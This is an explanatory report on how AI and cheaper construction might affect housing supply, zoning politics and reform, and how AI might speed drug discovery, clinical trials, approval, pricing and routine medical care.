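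In the later surveys, the researchers randomly told some people that the extra homes came from the state overriding local rules, and others that they came from a new technology that made building cheaper. The cause made little difference to their answers. Elmendorf told Grossmann that when the cause was cheaper building, about 40% expected existing homes to cost more, 30% expected them to cost less and 30% expected no change. That scenario is close to construction by robots, and most people did not expect it to make existing homes cheaper.

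*The Folk Economics of Housing* (Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija, 2025) finds that people's beliefs about whether more building lowers prices are weak. Respondents often changed their answers when asked again, but they consistently blamed developers and landlords for high prices. Large majorities in both parties support price controls and restrictions on people they see as bad actors, and think these would do more for affordability than extra building.

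The surveys can't show that people who changed their minds about supply would also change their votes. A later experiment by the same researchers comes closer. They showed some people a video, less than two minutes long, explaining that tenants of a new luxury building leave older homes, other people move into those, and after about five rounds of moves, homes open up for people on middle and low incomes. The video raised support for state laws that allow more building, and the increase was about three times what a typical political message produces. Elmendorf doesn't know whether the effect would survive an opposing campaign about developers' profits. An earlier experiment by other researchers suggests it might not, since emphasising those profits cut support for new housing by 20 percentage points.

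Annoyance with a particular building probably matters most at a hearing about that building, while beliefs about prices probably matter more when a state legislature is debating a general rule.

### What reform has done

The best-known upzoning, a rule change that allows more homes on the same land, took place in Auckland, New Zealand. In 2016, after its local governments merged, the city upzoned almost three-quarters of its residential land. MacroBusiness' *Housing supply YIMBYs exposed again* (2024), a sceptical account, says researchers credited the change with tens of thousands of new homes over five years and found that rents rose much more slowly than they would have otherwise.

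Fresh Economic Thinking's *The Auckland myth* disputes that the reform increased building at all. It objects that the researchers drew a straight line through permit numbers that move in cycles. If permits were already recovering from a slump, the line would run too low, and the reform would get credit for homes that the recovery would have produced anyway. It also objects that they counted permits instead of finished homes. Three permitted townhouses that replace one old house add only two homes, and none if they are never built.

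*Dispelling myths*, a review of the dispute, argues that the critics misread the original methods and rely on poor analyses of their own. The complaint about permits is reasonable, but correcting for it would change the estimated size of the effect more than its direction, unless most of the permitted homes were never built.

American evidence is thinner. New Rochelle, a suburb of New York, allowed more flats near its station and sped up permits. According to the Institute for Progress' *The success of the new federal housing law now rests on states*, the suburb added homes at more than twice the national rate from 2017 to 2021, and its rents fell by 13% after inflation between 2017 and 2023. But the institute chose New Rochelle as a model, and a single success can't show what the average reform does. Researchers who compare many cities have trouble even measuring reforms. In March 2026,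 Stacy, Freemark and Lo were still defending their earlier study of such reforms against four critics in *Reply to "A Critique of an Urban Studies Article"*.

States can also override local rules. California did so for accessory dwellings, small second homes on the same plot as an existing house. Elmendorf says the law worked because it combined a building size that every city must allow, automatic approval, and a ban on cities adding fees or requiring low rents. Accessory dwellings rose from less than 1% of new homes in the state's major metropolitan areas to 20–25%. Part of that rise could reflect weak construction of other homes, but such a large change is hard to explain without the law.

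Legislators have been less willing to go further. A bill to do the same for owners who want to split a plot and build four homes on it did not get through its first committee.

### Why upzoning is slow

Gyourko supports upzoning but warns against expecting much from it soon. He cites recent studies of Chicago and New York in which upzoning increased built space by no more than 10–15% over several decades. If demand stayed the same, an increase of that size would lower rents by about 9–13% under the San Francisco estimate but only 2–3% under the German one.

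Supporters of easier building answer that cities have hardly tried it. Resnikoff (2026), in *There Is No Housing Affordability Without Building More Housing*, calls it a large and necessary step, though not a complete solution. Yglesias describes most reforms so far as small moves towards the radical idea that landowners should be free to build homes subject only to genuine safety and environmental rules. He cites the National Zoning Atlas, which finds that 56% of land for single-family homes requires lots of at least 40,000 square feet. The original Levittown lots were 6,000 square feet.

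That is far above the 7% that Bartik and colleagues report for minimum lot sizes over half an acre (about 21,800 square feet), probably because the atlas figure is a share of land, and large-lot zones cover a lot of land.

Resnikoff concedes in *The Case Against The Case Against YIMBYism* that little research exists on the long-term effects of major reforms. Gyourko's figures are therefore the best available for big, built-up cities, but they provide little information about suburbs, where empty land makes building easier.

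They also come from a time when building was expensive, which matters a great deal if robots make it cheap. Suppose a city upzones a plot with a $900,000 house to allow four flats that would sell for $700,000 each. If each flat costs $450,000 to build and demolition costs $50,000, a developer can pay at most $950,000 for the plot, less any profit. That is barely more than the house is worth, so few owners would sell. If building costs halve, the developer can pay up to $1.85 million, and many more owners would sell.

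Upzoning and cheap building would reinforce each other. Filling upzoned land with new housing now takes decades. Robots could greatly speed this up, until the new flats lowered prices and made further projects less attractive to developers.

### The federal law

The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act became law on July 11, 2026, after President Trump neither signed nor vetoed it, according to the law firm Nutter's *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act Attempts to Pave the Way*. He withheld his signature in protest over a separate voter ID bill, ABC11 reported in *Bipartisan housing bill becomes law without Trump's signature* (2026).

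The act does not override any zoning rule. According to committee documents quoted in the League of Minnesota Cities' *Federal Update*, the act's Republican sponsor, Senator Tim Scott, believes "zoning decisions are best made locally, not in Washington". The housing department (HUD) will publish model guidelines on lot sizes, parking, height limits and similar matters. NAHB lobbied for these guidelines, but councils are free to ignore them. Other sections let factories build manufactured homes without a permanent steel chassis and offer grants for pre-approved designs.

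Its boldest idea, the Build Now pilot, ties federal money to homebuilding. Cities that add homes more slowly than the median of their peers lose 10% of their Community Development Block Grant, a federal grant for housing and local projects, and the money goes to cities that add homes faster. Elmendorf considers the principle important but the sums very small. A city of 50,000 households with a $5 million grant would lose $500,000 a year, or $10 per household, which is unlikely to change many votes on a block of flats.

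Congress provided no new money with the act. Trumm (2026), in *Feds Hope to Boost Homebuilding with 'ROAD to Housing' Act*, warns that federal staff cuts also threaten its implementation. Only one of the act's 47 housing provisions, the Innovation Fund, has a specific authorised funding level, according to the nonprofit Enterprise Community Partners. The fund would reward places that are building more with grants of $250,000 to $10 million.

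By December 2026, the visible progress was mostly administrative. In October, HUD and the agriculture department agreed on a simpler process for environmental reviews, as the act requires (Planetizen, *HUD, USDA agree on framework to simplify housing environmental review standards*, 2026). In November, a Senate subcommittee released its 2027 funding bill for housing (NAHRO, *Senate THUD Subcommittee Releases FY 2027 Appropriations Bill*, 2026). The act may matter more as a precedent than for its effects in its first years.

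### AI on both sides of the hearing

AI could speed up permits by checking plans against the rules before a person looks at them. Bartik and colleagues' software correctly answered 96% of yes-or-no questions about zoning codes, which is impressive for research. But if a project has to meet 20 such rules and the errors are independent, the software would get all 20 right only 44% of the time. City staff would still need to check the answers, though newer models should make fewer mistakes.

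How much time plan-checking software would save depends on what causes the delay. If a block of flats takes twelve months to approve, with two months of plan checks and ten of hearings, redesigns and appeals, instant checks would shorten the wait by a sixth. A project allowed by right, which officials must approve if it meets the rules, might need only the two months of checks, so nearly all of its wait would disappear. The software would therefore cut the largest share of the wait in places that have already given up the power to refuse projects that meet the rules.

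Opponents of new housing can also use AI. A resident who once needed an evening or a lawyer to find the clause that a project breaks could use a chatbot to produce a well-argued objection within minutes. Planners would have to read and answer many more objections, and a larger share would identify real mistakes that could support a lawsuit.

Tenants could also use AI to write to councillors. Saving 25 cents a month isn't worth an evening, but it might be worth a minute, so people who now stay silent could start to take part. Councillors may respond by ignoring letters that took no effort and listening to people who come in person, among whom homeowners already seem to be overrepresented.

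### Whether AI wealth would soften the opposition

No city has been through growth of the kind that AI optimists predict, so what follows is reasoning and not evidence.

Cheaper building would leave more money to share with objectors. In the capped city, halving the construction cost saves $150,000 per home. A block of 50 flats would save $7.5 million, or $25,000 for each of the 300 nearest households. The landowner would normally get this money, but a council can demand a share in return for permission and use it to fund a park or lower taxes. The bargaining would need to be public, because bribery cases have damaged the reputation of developers and councils.

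Faster building would also annoy neighbours less. They might accept two weeks of robots working nearby more readily than two years of lorries, but the finished building would block just as much light.

However, richer residents might ask for more money to accept new building. A homeowner who earns $100,000 and would pay $2,000 a year to keep the street as it is might pay $6,000 on an income of $300,000, or much more if people spend a growing share of their income on exclusivity as they get richer. The saving from cheap construction can never exceed what construction used to cost, but the value of permission to build could keep rising as buyers got richer. Paying neighbours to accept new building might therefore still be worthwhile, if the price of a flat rose faster than the compensation they asked for.

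Job losses could further increase opposition to new building. Homeowners who lose their wages may have no large asset left except their house, and they would have more time to defend its value at hearings.

Hostility to AI might spread to housing if voters came to see new flats as homes for AI workers. Elmendorf notes that governors in states as different as New York and Texas have moved towards moratoriums on data centres. He thinks fear of AI and of higher energy bills explains this better than local annoyance does. By contrast, opponents of new homes in California have tried in three election cycles to put a measure restoring local control on the state ballot, but have so far never collected enough signatures.

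### Rules worth keeping

Some rules protect people from harm, and they would still be needed if building became cheap. Structural and fire codes might matter more, because a construction crew's mistake usually affects one house, while a mistake in a robot's instructions could appear in thousands of homes before anyone noticed. The company that printed the failed house in Iowa could tear it down because there was only one.

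New residents also need water, sewers, roads and school places. Robots could make pipes and classrooms cheaper, but they can't put more water in a river or widen a street lined with buildings. Charging developers for these costs is reasonable and does less harm than refusing to allow the homes.

Cheaper construction would put more pressure on environmental limits to building, because flood plains and fire-prone hillsides would become profitable to build on. But refusing permission for flats near city centres also harms the environment, since some of the people who would have lived there move to new suburbs and drive further.

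Many limits on lot size, height and parking are harder to defend this way. A rural house with its own well and septic tank needs a large plot, but where houses connect to a city sewer, a one-acre minimum mostly keeps out cheaper homes. Parking requirements would lose much of their purpose if self-driving cars could drop people off and leave.

Other rules need testing, such as the requirement in many American building codes that blocks of flats have two staircases. The second staircase takes up floor space and makes small plots difficult to use, and Yglesias thinks the safety case for it is bogus. The new federal act allows grants for pilot blocks of three or more storeys with a single staircase, so cities will be able to see how much cheaper such buildings are and use fire records to judge their safety.

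## Medical advances: discovery, trials, approval and price

To get permission to sell a new drug, a company has to test it on patients for years, and AI cannot make a year-long treatment finish sooner. How soon better treatments would arrive therefore depends on how much of the testing time is avoidable. Those treatments could still be unaffordable, because a company with a patent can charge hundreds of dollars for a pill that costs cents to make.

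### A century of biology in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has a PhD in biophysics, predicted that AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He meant AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. It would have no body, but it could control laboratory robots or tell human researchers which experiments to run.

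Amodei thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, often a tool such as the gene editor CRISPR or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of progress in biology. A small number of people make these discoveries, often more than once, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. Since most such discoveries don't depend on one another, millions of AI researchers could pursue many at once. He guesses that AI would make these discoveries at least ten times as fast.

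He concedes that intelligence can't remove every delay. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, some experiments must wait for the results of others, and the data is often poor. Living things are also so complicated that their reactions are hard to predict. For these reasons he is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress into one year.

Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, argues that biology lacks the datasets and general tools such an AI would need. Amodei expects AI to invent better tools and collect the data itself. That is plausible for anything a laboratory can measure in weeks, but collecting data on a drug's effects in people over twenty years still takes twenty years.

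Some of his predictions go further than a compressed century of progress would. Death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year, and he thinks AI could cut them by 95% or more. At that rate, they would fall by 87% in a century and take 148 years to fall by 95%. He also suggests that lifespans could double to about 150, as life expectancy nearly did in the last century. As he acknowledges, that increase came mostly from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, whereas a second doubling would require slowing ageing.

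Amodei repeated the main forecast at Davos in 2025, according to Data Phoenix's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Predicts AI-Driven Biology Revolution by 2030*. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay on AI's dangers, he wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) is "cautiously ambivalent" about the size of such forecasts but agrees that AI is changing science in the direction they describe.

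If powerful AI arrived in 2027, Amodei's forecast period would end between 2032 and 2037. A drug that entered trials in 2028 and took as long as drugs do now would reach patients in about 2038. The forecast can come true for patients only if trials get much faster, which he thinks is possible. He expects drugs that work very well to take about a year from start to finish.

### From a target to a pharmacy

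Drug researchers start by choosing a target, usually a protein that helps cause a disease. They look for a molecule that changes what the target does, and chemists adjust it until the body can absorb it without too much harm. After animal tests, the company asks a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for permission to test the drug in people.

Phase 1 tests safety, often in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests for early evidence of benefit in patients, and Phase 3 tests whether the benefit holds in a larger group. If the drug passes, the company applies for approval, manufactures it in bulk and negotiates with insurers and governments over who will pay.

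The figures below on how long trials take and how many drugs pass come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, published in 2021 by the industry group BIO with two data companies. The costs and the figures for the earlier stages come from *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010) by Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. The costs would be considerably higher in today's dollars.

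| Stage | Years | Share that pass | Cost per drug tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | 51% | $13.5 million |
| Animal tests | 1.0 | 69% | $5 million |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 | 52% | $15 million |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 | 29% | $40 million |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 | 58% | $150 million |
| Application and approval | 1.3 | 91% | $40 million |

The whole process takes 16 years. Only 7.9% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market, so for each approval the industry pays for about 13 Phase 1 trials, seven Phase 2 trials and two Phase 3 trials. Including failures, an approved drug costs about $1.2 billion, before any return to investors whose money was tied up for years. Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, puts the usual time and cost at more than ten years and over $2 billion, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug*.

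If AI could find and refine molecules instantly and at no cost, developing a drug would take 11.5 years instead of 16, and the cost per approved drug would fall by about 27%. That would help patients a great deal, but it is still far slower than Amodei describes.

If AI also doubled the share of drugs that get through trials, from 7.9% to 15.7%, each successful drug would take as long as before, but researchers would need fewer attempts to find one. If they put one new drug for a disease into Phase 1 every year until one worked, the first success at the 7.9% rate would on average be the thirteenth drug, which would start its trials nearly twelve years after the first drug.

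| | Discovery and animal tests | Wait until the successful drug starts trials | Trials and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5.5 years | 11.7 years | 10.5 years | 27.7 years |
| Instant discovery | 1.0 | 11.7 | 10.5 | 23.2 |
| Instant discovery and doubled success | 1.0 | 5.4 | 10.5 | 16.9 |

In this example, better drugs save more than six years, compared with four and a half for instant discovery. Researchers could shorten the wait further by testing many drugs at once. With 30 in trials, the chance that at least one succeeds is 91%. If each drug's chance of success doubled, 14 would give about the same result. But these figures assume that each drug succeeds or fails independently. If scientists have misunderstood the disease and all 30 drugs attack the same wrong target, they will all fail.

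### What AI-found drugs have done in trials

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counts results up to the end of 2023. In Phase 1, 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded, and in Phase 2, four of ten did. If those rates held and success rates in later stages stayed the same, 18% of AI-discovered drugs entering trials would reach the market, more than twice the usual share.

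The Phase 2 figure covers too few drugs to be reliable. Even if AI-found drugs were no better than others, there would be about a one-in-three chance of four or more in ten succeeding. The Phase 1 figure is unlikely to be luck, but that phase mostly tests safety, and whether a drug moves on is partly a business decision. A startup whose investors are waiting for news may continue with a drug that a large company would drop. Among industry trials that stopped early and had a stated reason, the reason is now a decision by the sponsor in six out of ten, up from three in ten, according to The Priority Review's *Aumseqa, Baxfendy, and Boehringer Ingelheim* (2026).

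AI sped up the early stages of developing Insilico's rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how AI first identified TNIK, a protein that promotes scarring, and then helped design a molecule to block it. Going from target to candidate drug took about 18 months. Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* gives the industry average as 2.5 to 4 years. A Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people found no serious obstacle.

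*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a Phase 2 trial of 71 patients in China. For 12 weeks, one group took a placebo and three groups took different doses of the drug. Patients could keep taking their usual medicines (*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*). The researchers measured how much air patients could blow out after a deep breath. On average, this rose by 98.4 ml in the group on the highest single dose, 60 mg once a day, and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group.

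These groups had only about 18 people each. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives an uncertainty range for the placebo result from a loss of 116 ml to a gain of 76 ml. If the 60 mg result is about as uncertain, the true difference between the two groups could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 ml. Quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, and the patients who stopped taking the drug did so mostly because of liver problems or diarrhoea, according to Drug Discovery and Development. The results justified a larger trial but did not establish that the drug works.

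Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that larger trial in July. It planned to enrol the first patient by September 2026, treat 320 patients for 52 weeks, publish first results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030 (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). Insilico had identified the target at the end of 2019, so the drug would take nearly eleven years to reach patients. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told reporters that after the candidate stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". If the 18 months of AI work had taken no time, approval would come in about spring 2029.

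### More ideas than laboratories can test

Newer general-purpose models are taking on work that used to need specialised software. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed shapes for small proteins meant to stick to five targets, and specialised models then filled in the amino acids and chose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) stuck to their target, with at least one success for each target. RFdiffusion, a specialised protein designer, achieved 19% in its original paper, though in a separate experiment.

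The models did better when they started from proteins that already worked. They rewrote the binding parts of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 70% of the 182 new versions still bound to their targets. On a computer benchmark, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. That model may already have closed the gap in the laboratory too. But binding to a target is an early step in developing a drug. Raising the success rate from one in nine to one in two would cut weeks of laboratory testing, but the trials that follow would still take years.

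Other systems automate the reading and planning that come before an experiment. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that did in hours what usually takes a research team weeks or months. Robin proposed an existing type of treatment for a common cause of blindness, but researchers still have to test whether it works.

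Systems like these can produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats checking AI's ideas as the biggest new problem for science funders.

A growing backlog of untested ideas can be useful. Suppose a laboratory can test five ideas a year, and one idea in ten is right. If it picks ideas at random, it finds an average of one right idea every two years, whether it has ten to choose from or a hundred. If AI can rank the hundred well enough that half of those it tests are right, the laboratory finds five every two years. The benefit depends on how well AI can predict which ideas will work, and in medicine only trials can really test those predictions.

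### Which delays are unavoidable

Insilico's plan allows four years from the first Phase 3 patient to approval. It allows 26 months to recruit the 320 patients, 12 to treat the last of them, one to analyse the results and three to write the application. Insilico expects the FDA to take another six months to decide.

Treatment lasts 12 months because the disease progresses slowly, and doctors need about a year to see whether the drug slows it. Animal tests also take a long time, because regulators usually want months of dosing in animals before people take a drug for years. Better AI would shorten these steps only if it found an earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome, such as a substance in the blood.

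Recruiting patients takes the longest, and statistical requirements determine how many a trial needs. Insilico expects to need about 50 hospitals, each of which would have to find only one suitable patient every four months. Doubling the number of hospitals could halve the wait if they had enough patients who weren't already in other trials. AI could also search medical records for people who qualify.

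The required number of patients depends on how well the drug works. For a measure such as lung capacity, each group needs roughly 16 × (v/d)² patients, where d is the average difference the drug makes and v is how much patients normally vary (their standard deviation). This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If v is 250 ml, the trial needs:

| Average benefit | Patients in each group |
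|---|---|
| 50 ml | 400 |
| 100 ml | 100 |
| 200 ml | 25 |

Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug, for example, adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it is worth taking. Testing a drug with twice the benefit takes a quarter as many patients, which is why he is optimistic about trials.

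His best example is the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators cleared in about nine months. Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial had about 43,000 volunteers, and 170 infections were enough to show that the vaccine worked, because 162 of them were in the placebo group. Those infections took only a few months to occur because the virus was spreading so fast. A trial of an equally effective vaccine against a rare disease would have taken years.

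Even a very effective drug must be tested on enough patients to show that it is safe. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For example, if 25 people take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be about one in eight. To rule out a side effect that harms one in 1,000, a company needs to test about 3,000 patients. The need for so many patients is a serious objection to one-year approvals for drugs that millions of fairly healthy people would take, but it matters much less for a drug against a cancer that would otherwise kill within months.

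Drugs against ageing combine all these problems. Waiting to see who lives longer would take decades, so Amodei thinks researchers most need a reliable early measure of how fast a person is ageing. Insilico already uses such "ageing clocks" to choose drug targets. Zhavoronkov says one target, TNIK, appears to affect lifespan, but that proving it will take multiple experiments. A drug might also change a clock's reading without helping the patient, and only long trials can reveal that.

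### Faster rules and the case for slow ones

Regulation causes a smaller part of the delay, and governments are trying to reduce it. In June 2026 the US health department published Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to speed up drug research and compete with trials in China and Australia. *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) lists the FDA's part in the plan. Some companies had been submitting more manufacturing data than a first trial in people requires, so the FDA clarified what it needs. The agency says this can save those companies 6 to 12 months.

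The agency also proposed a pilot in which drug companies work with universities or contract researchers and submit their applications in parts, so that reviewers can catch problems early. It launched the pilot on September 15 (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). In November the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, reported strong interest in it (RAPS, *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*).

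These changes let Phase 1 start sooner. A saving of 6 to 12 months is 3–6% of the 16 years in the table. The FDA has also proposed to test how AI could improve early trials. But companies and academics asked it to explain its goals and how it would measure success, RAPS reports in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

Faster paperwork also doesn't fix a badly planned trial. *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of QuantHealth, who thinks companies often fall short on trial design. QuantHealth sells AI for clinical trials, so Beca has a commercial interest in this view. But the table supports his point, since about seven in ten drugs that enter Phase 2 go no further.

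Britain's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments shows how much good organisation can speed up trials. It tested several drugs at once in ordinary hospitals, used short forms and excluded few patients. Within about 100 days, in 2020, it found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. It was quick partly because patients were easy to find in a pandemic and the outcome was known within 28 days, but trials for many other diseases could also test several drugs against one control group in a shared network of hospitals.

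The more radical proposal is to let companies sell drugs after Phase 2 and finish testing later. If rentosertib works, this would help many patients with lung fibrosis, because someone diagnosed in September 2026 would probably die before the planned approval in September 2030.

But about four in ten drugs that enter Phase 3 don't get through it. Selling every drug after Phase 2 would put them all on the market, some of them useless and some harmful. Early sale would also make Phase 3 trials harder to complete, since few people would accept a one-in-two chance of a placebo if their doctor could prescribe the drug. Regulators could ask companies to finish recruiting before they start selling, which would solve this problem but lose some of the time saved.

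Some harms also take a long time to appear. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, after a long trial found more heart attacks and strokes in patients who had taken it for over 18 months. A one-year trial would have missed this risk. Other harms appear quickly. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers received a new antibody within minutes of one another, and all six suffered organ failure within hours, although monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times larger. Giving the drug to one person first would have added a day to the trial and protected the other five.

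Simpler applications, shared trials and more hospitals taking part in trials would save time with little extra risk. Selling a drug earlier makes most sense when it has a large effect on a deadly disease. If Amodei is right that AI will produce many such drugs, more would qualify for earlier sale, but that wouldn't justify faster approval of drugs that haven't shown large effects.

### Why a cheap pill can be expensive

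A drug's price can be far above its manufacturing cost. Gilead launched its hepatitis C pill Sovaldi in the United States in 2013 at $84,000 for a 12-week course. Hill and colleagues (2014) estimated that manufacturing the same course in bulk would cost $68 to $136, so the list price was more than 600 times even the higher estimate. Cheaper manufacturing could hardly have changed that price, because in the textbook case the most profitable price under a patent depends mainly on what buyers will pay.

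Drug patents exist to pay for research. If a drug costs $1.2 billion to develop, including failures, and 100,000 people take it, each has to contribute $12,000 on average. If only 1,000 people have the disease, each has to contribute $1.2 million. Cheaper discovery and more successful trials would lower these sums. A government could instead cover them through another scheme, such as a prize for the inventor, and let any factory make the drug. Without such a scheme, the patent holder can keep charging the old price even after research gets cheaper.

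Faster trials would end the high price sooner. An American patent lasts 20 years from when the company applies for it, often before animal tests begin. If those tests and the trials take 11.5 years, 8.5 years of protection remain at launch. The law lets the company recover up to five years of the lost time, so cheap copies arrive in year 25. If testing took only four years, the company would not qualify for the extension, but it would have 16 years to sell the drug without competition instead of 13.5. Patients would get the drug in year 4 and cheap copies in year 20.

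AI could also bring competition before a drug's patent runs out. A patent on one molecule doesn't usually stop others from designing a different one for the same target, and AI makes that quicker. Gilead's average discount on its hepatitis C drugs rose to about 46% in 2015, after a rival drug appeared. But each rival still has to pay for its own trials, which keeps most imitators out.

Older drugs hold prices down too. When rentosertib was in Phase 2, the two main treatments for lung fibrosis, nintedanib and pirfenidone, were about to lose their patents. Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* reports the view that this would make them hard to displace. Insurers will pay much more for rentosertib only if it is clearly better. Governments can also negotiate prices. Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, now does this for some drugs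 that have been on sale for years, and its agency has finalised the rules for prices that take effect in 2029, according to The Priority Review.

Some advanced treatments are expensive to make. Amodei lists CAR-T cancer therapy among the great recent discoveries, and each treatment requires a laboratory to take immune cells from one patient, change them and return them to that patient. The first such product cost $475,000 when it went on sale in 2017. Robots could do much of this labour, so automation might lower the cost of these therapies far more than the cost of pills.

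### Care by AI

Doctors' work is easier to automate than a clinical trial. For example, a state could let an AI issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, and loosen supervision of the AI in stages.

The AI may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor has to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews each prescription after it is issued, and from then on only a weekly sample.

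The largest proportional savings come when doctors no longer check every prescription. If a doctor's time costs $240 an hour, a 15-minute visit costs $60. Checking the AI's choice might take two minutes, or $8. If a doctor checks one prescription in 20, the cost falls to an average of 40 cents per patient. Until then, every prescription still depends on a doctor's time.

Acne creams rarely do serious harm, which makes them a sensible place to start but a poor guide to riskier medicines. Even if none of the first 500 patients had a serious problem, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%. That rate would be unacceptable for a blood thinner that millions of people take, so regulators would need much larger pilots before extending the approach. An AI also can't take blood or feel a lump, and patients may prefer a human for bad news or long-term care.

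### Whether health spending would rise or fall

Cheaper visits and better drugs could still leave people spending more on health in total. Tyler Cowen said he expected this when he interviewed Sam Altman on Conversations with Tyler in October 2025. He thought new inventions would be worth the money, but that people might live to 98 and pay for health care all the way. Altman expected spending to fall "a bit", with savings from drugs, devices and the delivery of care. He said that many diseases now have "nothing but expensive chronic stuff" that doesn't work very well, and that AI would find cures or very cheap treatments.

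Altman's bet depends on cures that keep people out of hospital, because lower drug prices alone would not be enough. Pharmacy drugs took about 9% of American health spending in 2023, according to the US government's accounts, while hospitals took 31% and doctors and clinics 20%. Making pharmacy drugs free would therefore save about 9%, and halving the cost of doctors and clinics would save another 10%.

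Suppose health care costs $25,000 a year from age 65 for someone who dies at 80. The total is $375,000. If AI cuts the yearly cost by a third but the person lives to 98, the total rises to about $550,000. With those extra years, total spending falls only if the yearly cost drops by more than about 55%. A cure for Alzheimer's that spared people years of nursing might achieve that, while a drug that keeps a heart patient alive without curing the disease probably wouldn't.

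Longer lives could also bring in more money. Amodei expects Medicare's finances to improve radically because the ratio of working-age to retired people would change. That helps only if people have paid work or some other income during their extra healthy years, and few people would earn wages at 75 if AI could do every job.

Cowen's bet looks safer for the next ten years. Under current rules, most cures that AI finds from now on would reach patients after 2036. Patients can already ask AI about symptoms they would otherwise have ignored, and some will then seek tests and treatment. Altman's case gets stronger after those ten years, because the patents on the first AI-designed drugs will begin to expire.
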